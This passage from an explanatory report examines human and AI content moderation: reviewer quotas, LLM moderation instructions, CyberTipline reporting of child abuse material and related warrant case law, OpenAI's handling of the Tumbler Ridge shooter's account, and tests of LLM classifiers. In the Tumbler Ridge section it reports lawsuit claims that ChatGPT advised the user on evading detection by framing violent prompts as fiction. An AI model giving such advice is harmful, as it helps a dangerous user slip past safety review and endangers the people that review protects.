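Bullying and violence together made up 9% of all removals, but about 40% of the removals that software did not make. In both categories, the reviewer often has to work out how two people know each other or whether a threat is a joke. A TikTok spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company's reviewers also now concentrate on tasks that are "context-heavy but have lower prevalence".

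A quota set for a mix of easy and hard items can become impossible to meet once software handles the easy ones. Suppose nine items in ten take ten seconds each and the tenth takes a minute. A reviewer can then decide 240 items an hour, an average of 15 seconds each. If the quota stays at 240 when only the hard items are left, the reviewer has 15 seconds for each item that needs a minute.

Quality scores would fall as well. If a reviewer agrees with the checker on 99% of easy items and 80% of hard ones, their score would drop from about 97% on the old mix to 80% on hard items alone, although the reviewer is as good as before. A firm that kept Cognizant's 95% target would put nearly everyone at risk of dismissal. A manager who compared the reviewer's 80% with the software's score on easy items might conclude that the software was better.

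Shifting work to software has advantages for reviewers. TikTok said that its reviewers removed 60% fewer shocking or graphic videos once software handled more of them. If software also discards the obvious false alarms, real threats will make up a larger share of the queue and so be easier to notice, unless the queue becomes a mixture of many unusual harms.

Many hard cases may never reach the human queue, because software can misclassify them as easy. The reviewers told Bloomberg that AI reliably recognises children in pictures but has trouble detecting grooming in text, where an adult might write only "Let's party" or suggest moving to another app.

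### Writing judgment into instructions

When a language model makes the decision, much of the discretion moves to the people who write its instructions, choose its training data and decide how much it sees. Suppose that, before the student wrote the message about Jonah, they had told the model to escalate any statement that someone will kill a named person on a particular day. The model would escalate the message. If they had also made an exception for games, the model might correctly dismiss the message but also dismiss a real threat made during a game.

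The instructions have to cover exceptions that a person may apply without thinking. One reviewer told Bloomberg that AI could spot skimpy underwear but wouldn't make an exception for someone standing near water. Kevin described answering long lists of questions about a video of a fight, such as whether a hand came down at a certain speed and whether there was blood. He believed his answers were training the software. Whoever writes such a list decides which details count as violence, because details left off it can't affect the result.

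Written instructions for an AI model solve some of the problems that reviewers described. Reviewers at Cognizant sometimes followed outdated rules, whereas a company can update a model's instructions for every post at once. It can also test the old and new wording on the same 10,000 posts to see which decisions change, which no manager can do with the habits of a thousand reviewers. Fatigue and bonuses don't affect the model, and it can read the whole chat if the company gives it access.

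When an AI model replaces reviewers, a misjudgment in its instructions affects every case they cover. Some human reviewers will misinterpret a vague rule, but a second reviewer may disagree with the first. A second pass by the same model with the same instructions will usually give the same answer, so it corrects little. Bugs in ordinary software can also cause errors across many cases. In late 2025, one briefly more than doubled the number of false positives in Meta's enforcement.

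As with Gaggle's labels, a model trained on reviewers' decisions may repeat their mistakes, even after they have left. It can also miss new slang. A Nigerian reviewer whom Bloomberg calls Peter reported slurs that the AI had missed, and the system eventually learned to recognise some of them, including a derogatory word in Hausa. With fewer people reading posts in Hausa, the next such word may take longer to be noticed.

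Changing the model can also change decisions, even when the rules stay the same. Meta said in March 2026 that its published standards were not changing. By June it had told staff to stop using Google's Gemini for review and switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Two models, like two reviewers, can apply the same instruction differently in borderline cases, but a switch between models affects every post the new model handles.

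## Reports of child sexual abuse material to the police

Replacing a human reviewer with software can limit what the police may do with reports of suspected child sexual abuse images, even if the software is right. In much of the United States, officers need a warrant to look at a reported file unless someone at the company has already opened it or the file was public.

### From a platform to a detective

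A US platform that becomes aware of an apparent image or video of child sexual abuse must report it to the CyberTipline, which the nonprofit National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs. Since Congress passed the REPORT Act in 2024, platforms must also report online enticement of children and child sex trafficking. NCMEC tries to work out where the user or the child is and passes the report on. Within the United States, the report usually goes to a federal agency or to one of 61 regional Internet Crimes Against Children task forces, which investigate it themselves or send it to local police.

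US law doesn't require a platform to look for child sexual abuse material, to have a person check a flag before reporting it, or to fill in most of the report form. *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024) explains why Congress can't simply order platforms to search. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, but not searches a company makes for its own reasons. If the law forced platforms to search, they would be acting for the government, and courts could throw out the evidence they found.

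A platform must report a clear case, but a reviewer may have to judge whether a case is clear. The legal definition includes "lascivious exhibition" of a child's genitals, so the reviewer must distinguish an innocent photo of a baby in the bath from a similar one taken to arouse a viewer sexually. Grossman and colleagues found that platforms often have no specific guidelines for making this distinction.

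The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports containing 61.8 million files in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Just over 300 companies sent reports, and five of those companies sent more than three-quarters of them. About 77% of reports concerned users outside the United States, and 9%, or about 2 million, concerned users in the United States. NCMEC marked about one report in 400 as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger.

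OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports of child sexual abuse material for January to June 2026, or about 700 a day. By comparison, the company made about 200 police referrals about violence in the whole of the following quarter. The reports contained 126,226 pieces of content. OpenAI doesn't say how many of them a reviewer had checked.

These totals are a poor measure of how many children are being abused. Belgian police once received over 500 reports about a single offender in five months, and images of one child have appeared more than 1.4 million times in submissions to NCMEC over 20 years.

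### Whether anyone opened the file

Under the private search doctrine, US police can repeat a private party's search without a warrant, as long as they go no further. If a reviewer opened a photograph before the company reported it, an officer can open it too. The Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Wilson* (2021) dealt with a report of files that only software had examined.

Google's software matched four of Luke Wilson's email attachments with images that Google employees had earlier viewed and classified as child pornography. Nobody at Google opened Wilson's copies before the company reported them, and nobody at NCMEC opened them before sending them to a task force in San Diego. An officer there looked at them without a warrant, then described them in applications for warrants to search Wilson's email account and home.

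EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Says Warrantless Search of Google Files Automatically Reported to Police* (2021) explains that the trial court allowed the evidence because it found a "virtual certainty" that the files were identical to ones a Google employee had already identified. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, disagreed because the officer had seen what the files showed, while Google had learned only that they matched. The court vacated Wilson's conviction, according to The Federal Docket's *United States v. Wilson* (2021).

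Other appeals courts are divided. The Fifth Circuit in 2018 and the Sixth in 2020 let police open a file without a warrant if it matched one that company staff had viewed before. In *United States v. Maher*, the Second Circuit agreed with the Ninth on this point, because officers who looked at the image learned more than its hash value. An officer in Texas may therefore be free to open a file that an officer in California or New York would need a warrant to open.

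A warrantless search doesn't always end a prosecution. In *United States v. Holmes*, prosecutors conceded that a similar search was unlawful under *Wilson*. According to Daily Journal, they still argued that the court should admit the evidence because the officer acted in good faith or because the police would have found it anyway.

The trial court's argument in *Wilson* is strongest for exact matches, where there is almost no chance that the two files differ. It is weaker for software that also recognises altered copies, which sometimes matches unrelated pictures. One company that switched on PhotoDNA, a widely used program of this kind, got so many matches in 90 minutes, many of them false, that its reviewers would have needed eight months to check them. When a trained model flags a new image, no employee has ever seen it, so even the reasoning of the Fifth and Sixth Circuits would not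 clearly allow police to open it without a warrant.

An earlier ruling means that NCMEC often can't open the files either. In 2016 the Tenth Circuit held that NCMEC counts as part of the government, or as its agent, when it opens reported files. NCMEC disagrees, but it has stopped opening files that the company hasn't viewed if the report is going to US police.

Judges seem to grant these warrants readily. Grossman and colleagues heard of no refusals, and some task forces apply for batches that cover hundreds of unrelated reports. The main drawback is delay, which can last days or weeks according to The Decoder's *AI-generated child abuse reports delay investigations*. Until the warrant arrives, police can't sort the reports by what the images show, so a new picture of a toddler may wait alongside a joke that has circulated for years. At the time of the Stanford study, platforms had to keep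 the reported material for only 90 days, and some had deleted it before the police asked for more. Congress has since extended the period to a year.

### A box on the form

Police rely mainly on a box on the CyberTipline form, labelled "File Viewed by Company", to learn whether anyone opened a file. In 2023, task forces received 591,917 reports that contained at least one file and enough information to act on. The company had marked every file as viewed or publicly available in 51% of these reports, some files in 8%, and no files in 40%.

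A reviewer may have looked at a file even if the box is unticked. The full question on the form is whether the company viewed the "entire contents" of the file. At one platform, reviewers stop watching a video as soon as they see abuse, partly for their own well-being, so the platform leaves the box blank and explains in a free-text field that a reviewer saw abuse.

Other platforms tick the box when a file matches one that an employee viewed years ago, even if nobody has opened the new copy. Some federal investigators have responded by getting a warrant even when the box is ticked. In those cases, a reviewer may have looked at a disturbing image without saving the police any time.

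Platforms also have good reasons not to open every file. One employee told Grossman and colleagues that viewing all of them would be impossible at scale and that it "burns out the people with expertise". When a file is an exact copy of a known image, viewing it again hardly improves the accuracy of the identification and mainly serves to satisfy the courts.

In 2024, NCMEC was working on a way around the limits on which files it may open. If a new file that it can't open has the same hash as an old one it was allowed to view, police could open the old copy instead. Reviewers would then have to view the same material less often, but the method can't help with new images, which are the most likely to show a child nobody has identified yet.

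### Child or adult?

A reviewer's guess about someone's age can determine whether a company reports an image to anyone outside it. *Adults or Sexually Abused Minors?*, a New York Times report (Keller, 2022), described a training document that told Facebook's reviewers to "err on the side of an adult" when they were unsure. Antigone Davis, Meta's head of safety, confirmed the policy. According to Engadget, Facebook might still remove a sexual image of someone presumed to be an adult, but it wouldn't send the image to NCMEC.

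Reviewers at the outsourcing firm Accenture called the rule "bumping up", and all of those interviewed for a law journal article disagreed with it, according to a Verge report that MyJoyOnline republished. The Independent's *Facebook could be letting inappropriate pictures of children through moderation, report alleges* reports that Davis said the policy came from concern for the privacy of people who post sexual images of adults. Keller adds that the company worried about wrongly accusing people of posting illegal images. Apple, Snap and TikTok handled images differently when a person's age was unclear, according to PetaPixel's *Two Separate Reports Scrutinize Facebook’s Policies and Algorithm* (2022).

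The disagreement is partly about how bad each mistake is. If missing a child is nine times as bad as reporting an image of an adult, a reviewer should report anything with more than a 10% chance of showing a child. Facebook told reviewers not to report even an image that was as likely to show a child as an adult. That makes sense only if reporting an image of an adult is at least as bad as missing a child. The rule is easier to defend if nearly all the doubtful images show adults, or if each false alarm takes police time away from a real child. To find out how many show adults, someone would have to establish the ages of the people in a sample of these images, and many of those people would be impossible to identify.

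Most of a platform's incentives favor reporting when someone's age is unclear. A platform may break the law if it doesn't report material showing a 17-year-old, whereas if it reports a 22-year-old who looks 17, others bear most of the consequences. One officer told Grossman and colleagues that "a lot" of the reports show adults.

People who judge age by appearance can mistake a child for an adult or an adult for a child. Platforms have complained that an image on a list of known images shows an adult when NCMEC had already identified the person as a child. A former public defender asked a colleague to check a video that a client was charged with possessing. The colleague recognised the person in it as an adult performer, and the case was dismissed.

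### Reports that look the same

Grossman and colleagues interviewed 66 people, including 15 current or former platform employees, eight people at NCMEC, eight with experience in US law enforcement and several defence lawyers. About a quarter of those approached took part. Nearly all the US officers specialised in crimes against children, and the platforms that agreed to talk were probably among the more diligent, so the study may understate the problems.

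Many of those interviewed considered the CyberTipline extremely valuable, but the police struggled to decide which reports to investigate first. Of two reports that each describe a user who uploaded one image, one might lead nowhere and the other to a child whom the uploader is abusing. One such report led to five arrests, including that of a person who was selling his son. A task force detective could be responsible for 2,000 reports a year, roughly one for every working hour. Estimates of the share of reports that lead to an arrest range from 5% to 7.6%.

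Some reports concern pictures that meet the legal definition of abuse material but people share as a joke or in outrage. If the platform ticks a box marked "Potential Meme", NCMEC can label the report as informational, and police can usually ignore it. If nobody at the platform opens the file or ticks the box, an officer may get a warrant only to find a meme. Even without a warrant, closing such a report takes several minutes. A reviewer could often prevent this with one click, but the platform would pay for the reviewer's time and the police would benefit.

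Staff turnover makes careless reports more likely. NCMEC explained to platforms in an introductory call, not in writing, which details the police need, so a platform could lose that knowledge when the employee who took the call left. Technology companies hired away NCMEC's analysts. Police officers also moved on, because the work was too distressing or they needed wider experience for promotion. The study gives no error rates for new and experienced staff, so it can't show how many careless reports turnover caused.

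Sometimes a reviewer has a useful suspicion but doesn't write it down. One officer kept receiving reports about accounts whose passwords had changed several times, which suggested that hackers had used them. The officer felt obliged to investigate the owners anyway, and in one recent case the account had been hacked. One sentence from the platform about a possible hack would have been enough for the officer to give such reports lower priority. Some platform employees refuse to include hunches because a wrong one could damage a prosecution. Another platform includes its assessments but asks police to verify them, and officers find its reports exceptionally helpful.

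Similar complaints came up in 2026 at the trial of New Mexico's case against Meta. *New Mexico jury hears about child sexual exploitation on Meta Platforms* (Hughes, 2026) reports testimony from Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's division for exploited children. McNulty wrote to Meta in 2023 that its reports lacked credibility with law enforcement, partly because of memes and hacked accounts. At the time, about two-thirds of the task forces were declining to accept Meta's reports. McNulty also said Meta had improved over the previous two years or so.

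*Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial* (Hughes and Dinzeo, 2026) reports that New Mexico officials described many of Meta's tips as "trash". Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, blamed federal law for the over-reporting. This is a fair defence of reporting memes that meet the legal definition, but the law doesn't prevent Meta from labelling them as memes. The testimony doesn't separate reports sent automatically from those a reviewer had checked, so it can't show how much of the problem human review would have solved.

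In one case from the Stanford study, a platform had been automatically reporting many files that its AI tool mistook for abuse material. NCMEC emailed the company about the mistaken reports, but so kindly that the company didn't realise how serious the problem was until it learned that NCMEC would name it publicly.

Human review wouldn't make every report useful. In 2025 Amazon AI Services sent over 1.1 million reports of suspected abuse material in AI training data, none with usable information about offenders or victims. A reviewer could have confirmed what the images showed, but might have had no way to find out who made or uploaded them. NCMEC says Amazon's reports improved significantly in early 2026.

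More than 10% of all company reports in 2025 lacked the information needed to tell where the offence took place. This was true of over half the reports from each of several companies, including Character Technologies, X.AI and Lightspeed Systems, which sells monitoring software to schools. According to The Washington Times (2026), Senator Charles Grassley wrote to technology companies about inadequate reports.

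### Too many reports or too few

Over-reporting is the safer mistake only if the police have time for every report. They can then close the needless ones, whereas a missing report may leave a child with an abuser. But suppose a detective receives 2,000 reports, of which 20 would lead to a child who is being abused, and has time to investigate only 500. If the reports all look alike, the detective will find about five of the children.

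Now suppose that reviewers label 1,000 of the reports as useless and are wrong about one of the 20 real cases. The detective can investigate half of the remaining 1,000 and will find nine or ten children. The reviewers have hidden one real case, but the police reach nearly twice as many children as they would without the labels. If the detective had time for all 2,000 reports, the labels would only do harm, by hiding that case.

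These invented numbers rest on the assumption that reviewers can recognise a useless report. Reviewers can recognise a popular meme, but they can seldom tell from a single image whether the person who uploaded it is abusing a child. Labelling a report is also safer than dismissing it, because police can return to a labelled report if they later learn more about the user.

Delays by the police can be as harmful as a missed case. In Washington State, the foster parent of abused children was arrested six months after a task force received a report. A lawsuit against two police departments and the state ended in a $10.5 million settlement. Some local departments have since left their task forces, partly because they fear similar lawsuits, which leaves more reports for the departments that remain.

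A false report can harm a user before any officer reads it. A former employee of one platform said the company suspended reported users from all its products. Police may then investigate someone whose account was hacked or whose email address a stranger used to sign up. Nobody seems to publish the number of people wrongly reported. It can't be worked out from the low arrest rate, because many reports that lead to no arrest may be accurate ones that the police had no time to pursue.

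Some evidence about under-reporting comes from Europe. In December 2020, EU privacy rules stopped platforms from scanning voluntarily for abuse material, and reports concerning EU countries fell by about 58% until a temporary exemption took effect, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*. The exemption expired on April 3, 2026. Abuse is very unlikely to have fallen by 58% when scanning stopped, so police must have lost many accurate reports. The number of children affected depends on how many of the lost reports were memes, duplicates or cases that police would never have had time to investigate.

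## Two incidents: an unreported ChatGPT account and a cancelled gun alert

US platforms have to report apparent images of child sexual abuse, but OpenAI applied its own threshold when a ChatGPT user described gun violence in June 2025. It banned her account and did not tell the police. On February 10, 2026, the user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed her mother and half-brother in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students, an educational assistant and herself at the local secondary school. Less than four months earlier, security software at a school in Baltimore County, Maryland, had flagged a bag of crisps as a gun. Staff cancelled the alert within about two minutes, but armed police still came.

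### From flag to ban

Two weeks after the shooting, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the company's decision in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. Software had detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned the account but, O'Leary wrote, "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral.

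The letter does not mention any disagreement, but The Wall Street Journal had already reported one, which The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* summarises. Van Rootselaar had described scenes of gun violence over several days, and about a dozen employees discussed what she wrote. Some saw signs of possible real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, but the managers decided against it. The Journal has also reported on a 2025 meeting about roughly ten cases, and on a warning from OpenAI's legal team against over-reporting.

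After the ban, Van Rootselaar opened a second ChatGPT account on the same device, according to NPR's *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (2026). OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but the company discovered this account only after her name became public, so the first account was the reviewers' only opportunity to warn anyone. OpenAI then gave the information to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), who confirmed that the company had contacted them after the shooting.

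OpenAI staff read this account's messages in time but disagreed about what to do. Low pay and haste don't explain the decision. The plaintiffs suing OpenAI describe its Intelligence and Investigations Team as a unit of threat-assessment and counterterrorism professionals, according to ABC News' *ChatGPT helped school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026). A dozen people debated this one account, which is far more attention than a contractor can give an item in 12 seconds. Other OpenAI staff may have had more messages than they could read, as Pulitzer Center described, but the dispute over this account isn't about a backlog.

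### What "imminent and credible" meant

A spokeswoman told the Journal that a referral would have required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed 'Dangerous'* quotes an earlier statement of the policy, which referred to "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others".

A threat can be credible without being imminent. The shooting took place eight months after the ban, so even a reviewer who was sure that Van Rootselaar would one day attack someone might have concluded that the threat wasn't imminent. On that reading, OpenAI applied its rule correctly, but the rule was bad at catching threats that build slowly. The investigators and their managers could have agreed on the facts and still disagreed about how soon an attack has to be expected for the threat to count as imminent.

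O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may never discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. This suggests that the older criteria gave those details a lot of weight. The chess player's message, "I'm going to kill Jonah on Friday", contains a target and a day. On a checklist of such details, it could look more urgent than messages from someone who has long been fascinated by shootings but never names a victim.

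In April 2026 OpenAI still described its threshold in nearly the same words, as an "imminent and credible" risk, although it no longer specified that the harm must be serious or physical. It now sends potentially serious cases to a more detailed investigation, where staff assess the risk using structured criteria and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary said that under the new procedure OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June. Since that decision would be reversed with little change in the official wording, people outside the company can't predict its referrals from the published threshold alone.

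O'Leary's assurance is also hard to test. She gave it after the outcome was known, when no company would want to say that it would make the same decision again. OpenAI had begun to revise its criteria several months before the letter, but O'Leary did not say whether anyone had used the new criteria to recheck accounts banned under the old ones. A recheck might have brought this account back to the reviewers, depending on when the new criteria took effect.

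### Who decided, and why

In March 2026, the parents of a critically wounded girl filed the first lawsuit, alleging that OpenAI knew the shooter was planning a mass attack (The Associated Press, *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting*, 2026). Other families sued in April, and people who had been at the school filed 30 more complaints in September. The September complaints made the more specific claim that the officials responsible for public relations had overruled the investigators (Bond, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). British Columbia's government also sued.

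| | OpenAI's account | The Wall Street Journal's report | The plaintiffs' claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did staff want to call the police? | O'Leary mentioned no disagreement | Some of about a dozen employees did | The investigations team recommended it, and leaders refused twice |
| Who made the decision? | Not chief executive Sam Altman or global affairs chief Chris Lehane | Senior managers | Lehane or someone under him, with Altman's approval |
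| Why did nobody call? | The messages did not meet the threshold | A spokeswoman gave the same reason | To protect OpenAI's image and valuation and avoid liability |

The plaintiffs make their claim about Lehane "on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that they believe it but don't know it first-hand. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original decision or that the investigators report to him in any way. Kwon also denied that political or public relations factors play a role. OpenAI said in a December court filing that Altman was not involved either, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen's Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

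These denials are specific enough for a court to check against emails and meeting notes. But Kwon isn't a neutral witness, because both the investigators and the legal department report to him. He also rules out Lehane without saying who did decide. If the investigators recommended a referral, someone else, perhaps in Kwon's part of the company, must have turned it down.

The plaintiffs suggest that OpenAI avoided a referral because it would have meant giving the police chat logs in which ChatGPT was coaching a teenager in mass murder. OpenAI denies that it was protecting its valuation, its image or a planned sale of shares. The reported warning from its lawyers fits either version, since lawyers may worry about over-reporting because of users' privacy or the company's liability. A manager can also sincerely believe in a high threshold for reporting that happens to suit the company. Tim Marple,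 who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people examining these safety systems are those who make money from them.

Much of the evidence is still not public. Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* that the company had turned down the provincial government's request for the chats. OpenAI is also contesting an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). On December 3 a US judge allowed the plaintiffs to publish most of the chats they quote, with weapons instructions and third parties' names redacted, but the judge has not yet decided about the complete logs.

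OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. In its December motion to dismiss the lawsuits, it said that ChatGPT had refused more than 1,800 of Van Rootselaar's prompts and recommended professional help more than 500 times. It added that more than 10,000 messages didn't mention the school or any plaintiff. A few messages can reveal a danger that thousands of others don't, so these totals don't settle what the reviewers should have done. The plaintiffs' lawyers chose only a few quotations, though, and those can't show how the whole conversation looked to a reviewer in June.

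OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the lawsuits. It argues that it had no legal duty to warn the police, unlike a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens an identifiable person, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). If the judge agrees, the claims based on that duty could fail without any ruling on whether the decision not to report the account was reasonable. A hearing on the motion is scheduled for February 11, 2027.

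### The privacy case for a high threshold

Very few people who write about shootings to a chatbot will ever shoot anyone. The others may be working on a thriller, reacting to the news or describing a thought that frightens them. O'Leary wrote that hundreds of millions of people use OpenAI's products.

Suppose that ChatGPT has 500 million users, that 50 of them will attack someone in the coming year, and that OpenAI's software and reviewers would identify 45 of the 50. If they also wrongly flag one harmless user in 100,000, OpenAI would refer about 5,000 harmless people to the police, or 111 for each attacker identified. Even at one in a million, it would refer 500, or 11 for each attacker identified. These figures are invented, but with any realistic ones OpenAI would still refer more harmless people than attackers.

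A needless referral to the police can do serious harm. Strangers learn what someone wrote in private, and armed officers may turn up at the home of a person in distress who has had no chance to explain. In the United States, police generally need a warrant to demand the contents of private messages, and to get one they must convince a judge that they have good reason. The user loses that protection if a company volunteers the messages on a weaker suspicion. OpenAI also has users in countries whose police may treat talk of an uprising as a threat of violence, so a loose threshold could put dissidents in danger.

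People may also stop confiding in a chatbot if they think it reports them, including some whom it could have steered towards help. Students in Lawrence similarly said that monitoring blocked their messages to counsellors. OpenAI gave privacy as its reason for not referring self-harm cases to the police, according to TechNadu. ChatGPT's advice to seek help didn't stop Van Rootselaar, but it may still help other people.

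These are strong reasons not to report everyone whom the software flags. They are weaker when trained investigators have read an account, judged its owner dangerous and recommended a call. By then OpenAI has already read the messages, and far fewer users are involved. Banning the account is also a poor substitute for a referral. A ban stops the user from misusing that account, but they remain as dangerous as before, and if the ban works, OpenAI can no longer see what they do next.

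The police may also know something that a reviewer doesn't. NPR reports that officers had visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over concerns about her mental health and had temporarily removed guns from it. To OpenAI's staff she was a stranger writing about violence, but the local police would have known her and known that her home had contained guns. Like a principal who knows the chess club, they could have interpreted the flag using that context, though in this case it would have made the messages more alarming.

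British Columbia's lawyers argue that one phone call to the RCMP could have prevented the attack. It might have, but the police already knew of the attacker's troubles and did not stop her. The call would also have come eight months before the attack, when there may have been no crime to investigate. A referral would have improved the chances of stopping her, but nobody can now measure by how much.

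### How many similar accounts led to nothing?

In April 2026, Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police to the banned account, in a letter quoted in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The apology doesn't show that the decision was unreasonable at the time. Anyone who reads the messages now knows that the user went on to kill, which makes the warning signs look much clearer.

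Some of the most disturbing passages that the plaintiffs quote also date from after the ban, so the reviewers could not have seen them in June 2025. They include advice from ChatGPT on evading detection by presenting violent prompts as fiction, and a conversation on the day of the attack about the timing of school shootings. The reviewers saw an account that the software had flagged for "gun violence activity and planning", according to one of the April lawsuits. That label covers both activity and planning, so the software may not have found a plan.

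To judge the decision fairly, we would need to know how many other accounts looked equally worrying and led to nothing. Suppose that in one year OpenAI's investigators recommended referring ten users to the police, and one of them later attacked a school. Referring all ten would have meant nine needless visits. Suppose also that referring the attacker had a one-in-five chance of preventing the attack. Referring all ten would then be worthwhile if an attack is more than 45 times as bad as a needless visit, which few people would doubt. But with 1,000 such users and one attacker, the attack would have to be about 5,000 times as bad. An attack that kills eight people may still be that much worse than a short, polite visit, but this is less obvious if officers draw their guns during some visits.

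The Journal's figure of about ten cases is the closest thing to such a count, but staff probably held meetings only about accounts that someone already considered serious. If the choice did concern so few users, the argument about numbers would be weak, because ten referrals in a year would have taken little police time and exposed few people. OpenAI has not published how many similar accounts its staff closed without a meeting, or what became of their owners.

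The company could run a better test by mixing the June 2025 messages with those of other users it banned for violence and removing the names. It could then ask outside specialists who had not read the published chats which accounts they would refer. The managers' decision would look poor if the specialists picked out this account and a handful of others, but if they picked out hundreds, both the decision and the legal team's warning would look more defensible.

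OpenAI's more recent count of over 200 referrals in three months doesn't show where the threshold was in 2025. At that rate, it would refer about 800 users a year, or fewer than two in every million if it has 500 million users. Governments sent OpenAI only 28 emergency requests for user data in the first half of 2026, so if its staff don't report a dangerous user, the police are unlikely to ask about that user, at least in an emergency.

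### The Baltimore County alert

The school in Baltimore County used software that checks its security camera footage for guns. One evening in October 2025, the software flagged a 16-year-old student holding a bag of crisps. The district's safety staff looked at the alert, saw there was no gun and cancelled it within about two minutes.

The school's administrators had received the alert too. The principal reported it to the school's police officer, apparently without realising that the safety staff had cancelled it, and the officer called for support. Armed police arrived, handcuffed the student, searched him and found no weapon.

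The reviewers quickly and correctly cancelled the alert, but their decision had no effect because the principal had received the alert at the same time they did. Gaggle holds a flag until a reviewer has read it, so a dismissal stops it completely. In Baltimore County, the alert had already been sent, so a cancellation could work only if everyone who had received the alert also received the cancellation and understood it.

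Sending the alert to everyone at once makes sense, because if the student had been carrying a gun, people could have died during a two-minute wait for a reviewer. But this arrangement needs a reliable way to cancel alerts, so the report by Maryland's inspector general for education deals with authority and training. If safety staff can cancel an alert but can't call off the police, their decision is only advisory. A principal who has never practised with the system may not think to check for a cancellation before picking up the phone.

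### One approval or two

In Sah and Stiglitz's terms, OpenAI had a hierarchy, because a call to the police needed the approval of both the investigators and the people above them. Baltimore County had a polyarchy, because the principal could escalate an alert that someone else had dismissed. Their theory predicts that a hierarchy will miss more real threats and a polyarchy will act on more false alarms, which is how the two systems failed.

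In both cases, too, the people who made the final decision had less information or experience than the reviewers. The principal did not know what the safety staff had found. OpenAI's managers may have read the same messages as the investigators, but they probably had less experience assessing threats. Their authority to decide didn't make them more likely to be right, and the same was true of the managers at Gaggle who overruled a worried reviewer.

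OpenAI's investigators needed a way to press their recommendation or have someone independent consider it. Baltimore County's safety staff needed a way to make sure a cancellation reached the principal and the police before anyone drew a gun. Paying reviewers more and giving them more time could not have fixed either problem.

Baltimore County shows that a false alarm can reach the police even after a prompt and correct human check. If the Journal's report is accurate, Tumbler Ridge shows that specialists can recognise a dangerous user and still fail to get a warning out. These cases can't show how often either failure happens, because we know about them only through their outcomes. Nobody files a lawsuit or writes a news story when a manager rightly blocks a needless referral, or when a principal sees the cancellation and doesn't make the call.

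A school district could count the uneventful cases fairly easily by comparing its log of cancelled alerts with police records of calls to its schools. This would be harder for OpenAI, which could list every referral that its investigators recommended and its managers refused, but often couldn't find out what those users did next.

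## Changes to review that have been tested, and what the law requires

MagicSchool, an American company that sells AI tools to schools, had a problem similar to the one Gaggle's reviewers faced. Its software flagged thousands of items, almost none of which mattered. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company removed most of the false alarms before anyone had to read them.

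### Making the software check again

MagicSchool's software looks for faults in what the company's own chatbots and lesson-planning tools write, not in what students write. It consists of 21 classifiers, each a language model instructed to find one kind of failure, such as mishandling a crisis or flattering a student. Analysts read the flags and decide whether to change the product. Over six months the classifiers reported 140,000 failures, but a second model could not confirm 94% of them.

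The team picked the best model for each classifier and rewrote many of the instructions so that doubtful or minor faults no longer counted. For 16 of the classifiers, it ran the same model three to five times on each item and raised a flag only if every run found a failure. On 2,482 invented exchanges, flags fell from 4,002 to 88 while the real failures among them rose from 24 to 43, which raised precision from 0.6% to 49%. Requiring more runs to agree can't catch extra failures, so some of the gain must have come from the new models and instructions.

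The team also tested whether the software would still flag severe failures, using 570 invented cases. It flagged all of them, but the team had kept only unambiguous cases. Suppose a single run detects an obvious failure 99.9% of the time and a subtle one 70% of the time. If runs are independent, three in a row will all detect the obvious failure 99.7% of the time, but the subtle one only 34% of the time. Runs of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real drop in detection would be smaller, but a test that contains only obvious failures can't measure it.

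Some of the tests were also small. One classifier was tested on only 12 severe cases, and a classifier that catches 80% of such cases would catch all 12 about 7% of the time. The team tuned the software on the same 2,482 exchanges it used to measure the improvement. It also verified only the flagged items, so nobody knows how many failures both versions missed.

Rohlfs and colleagues say that the unanimous rule would not be appropriate for front-line moderation. With student messages, for example, an instruction to ignore anything that calls for judgment would dismiss the message about Jonah, even when the writer half means it. A school monitoring company could more safely copy MagicSchool's practice of recording items on which the runs disagree and giving them a lower priority. It could send these items to reviewers after the unanimous ones instead of dropping them.

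### Sending likely disagreements to a panel

People disagree about flags more often than the records show. In the public Reddit logs, fewer than 1% of items had first and last actions that were opposites and taken by different people. But when researchers asked volunteers from the same group to judge the same comments, the volunteers disagreed on 13% to 23% of them (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024, *Venire*). Normally only one volunteer sees a comment, so nobody notices when another would have decided differently.

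Venire is a tool that tries to find these cases in a Reddit group's queue. Its model uses the volunteers' past decisions to predict how each of them would vote on a new comment. If the predicted votes are split, Venire recommends a panel. Panel members can't see each other's votes until they have cast their own, and the majority decides.

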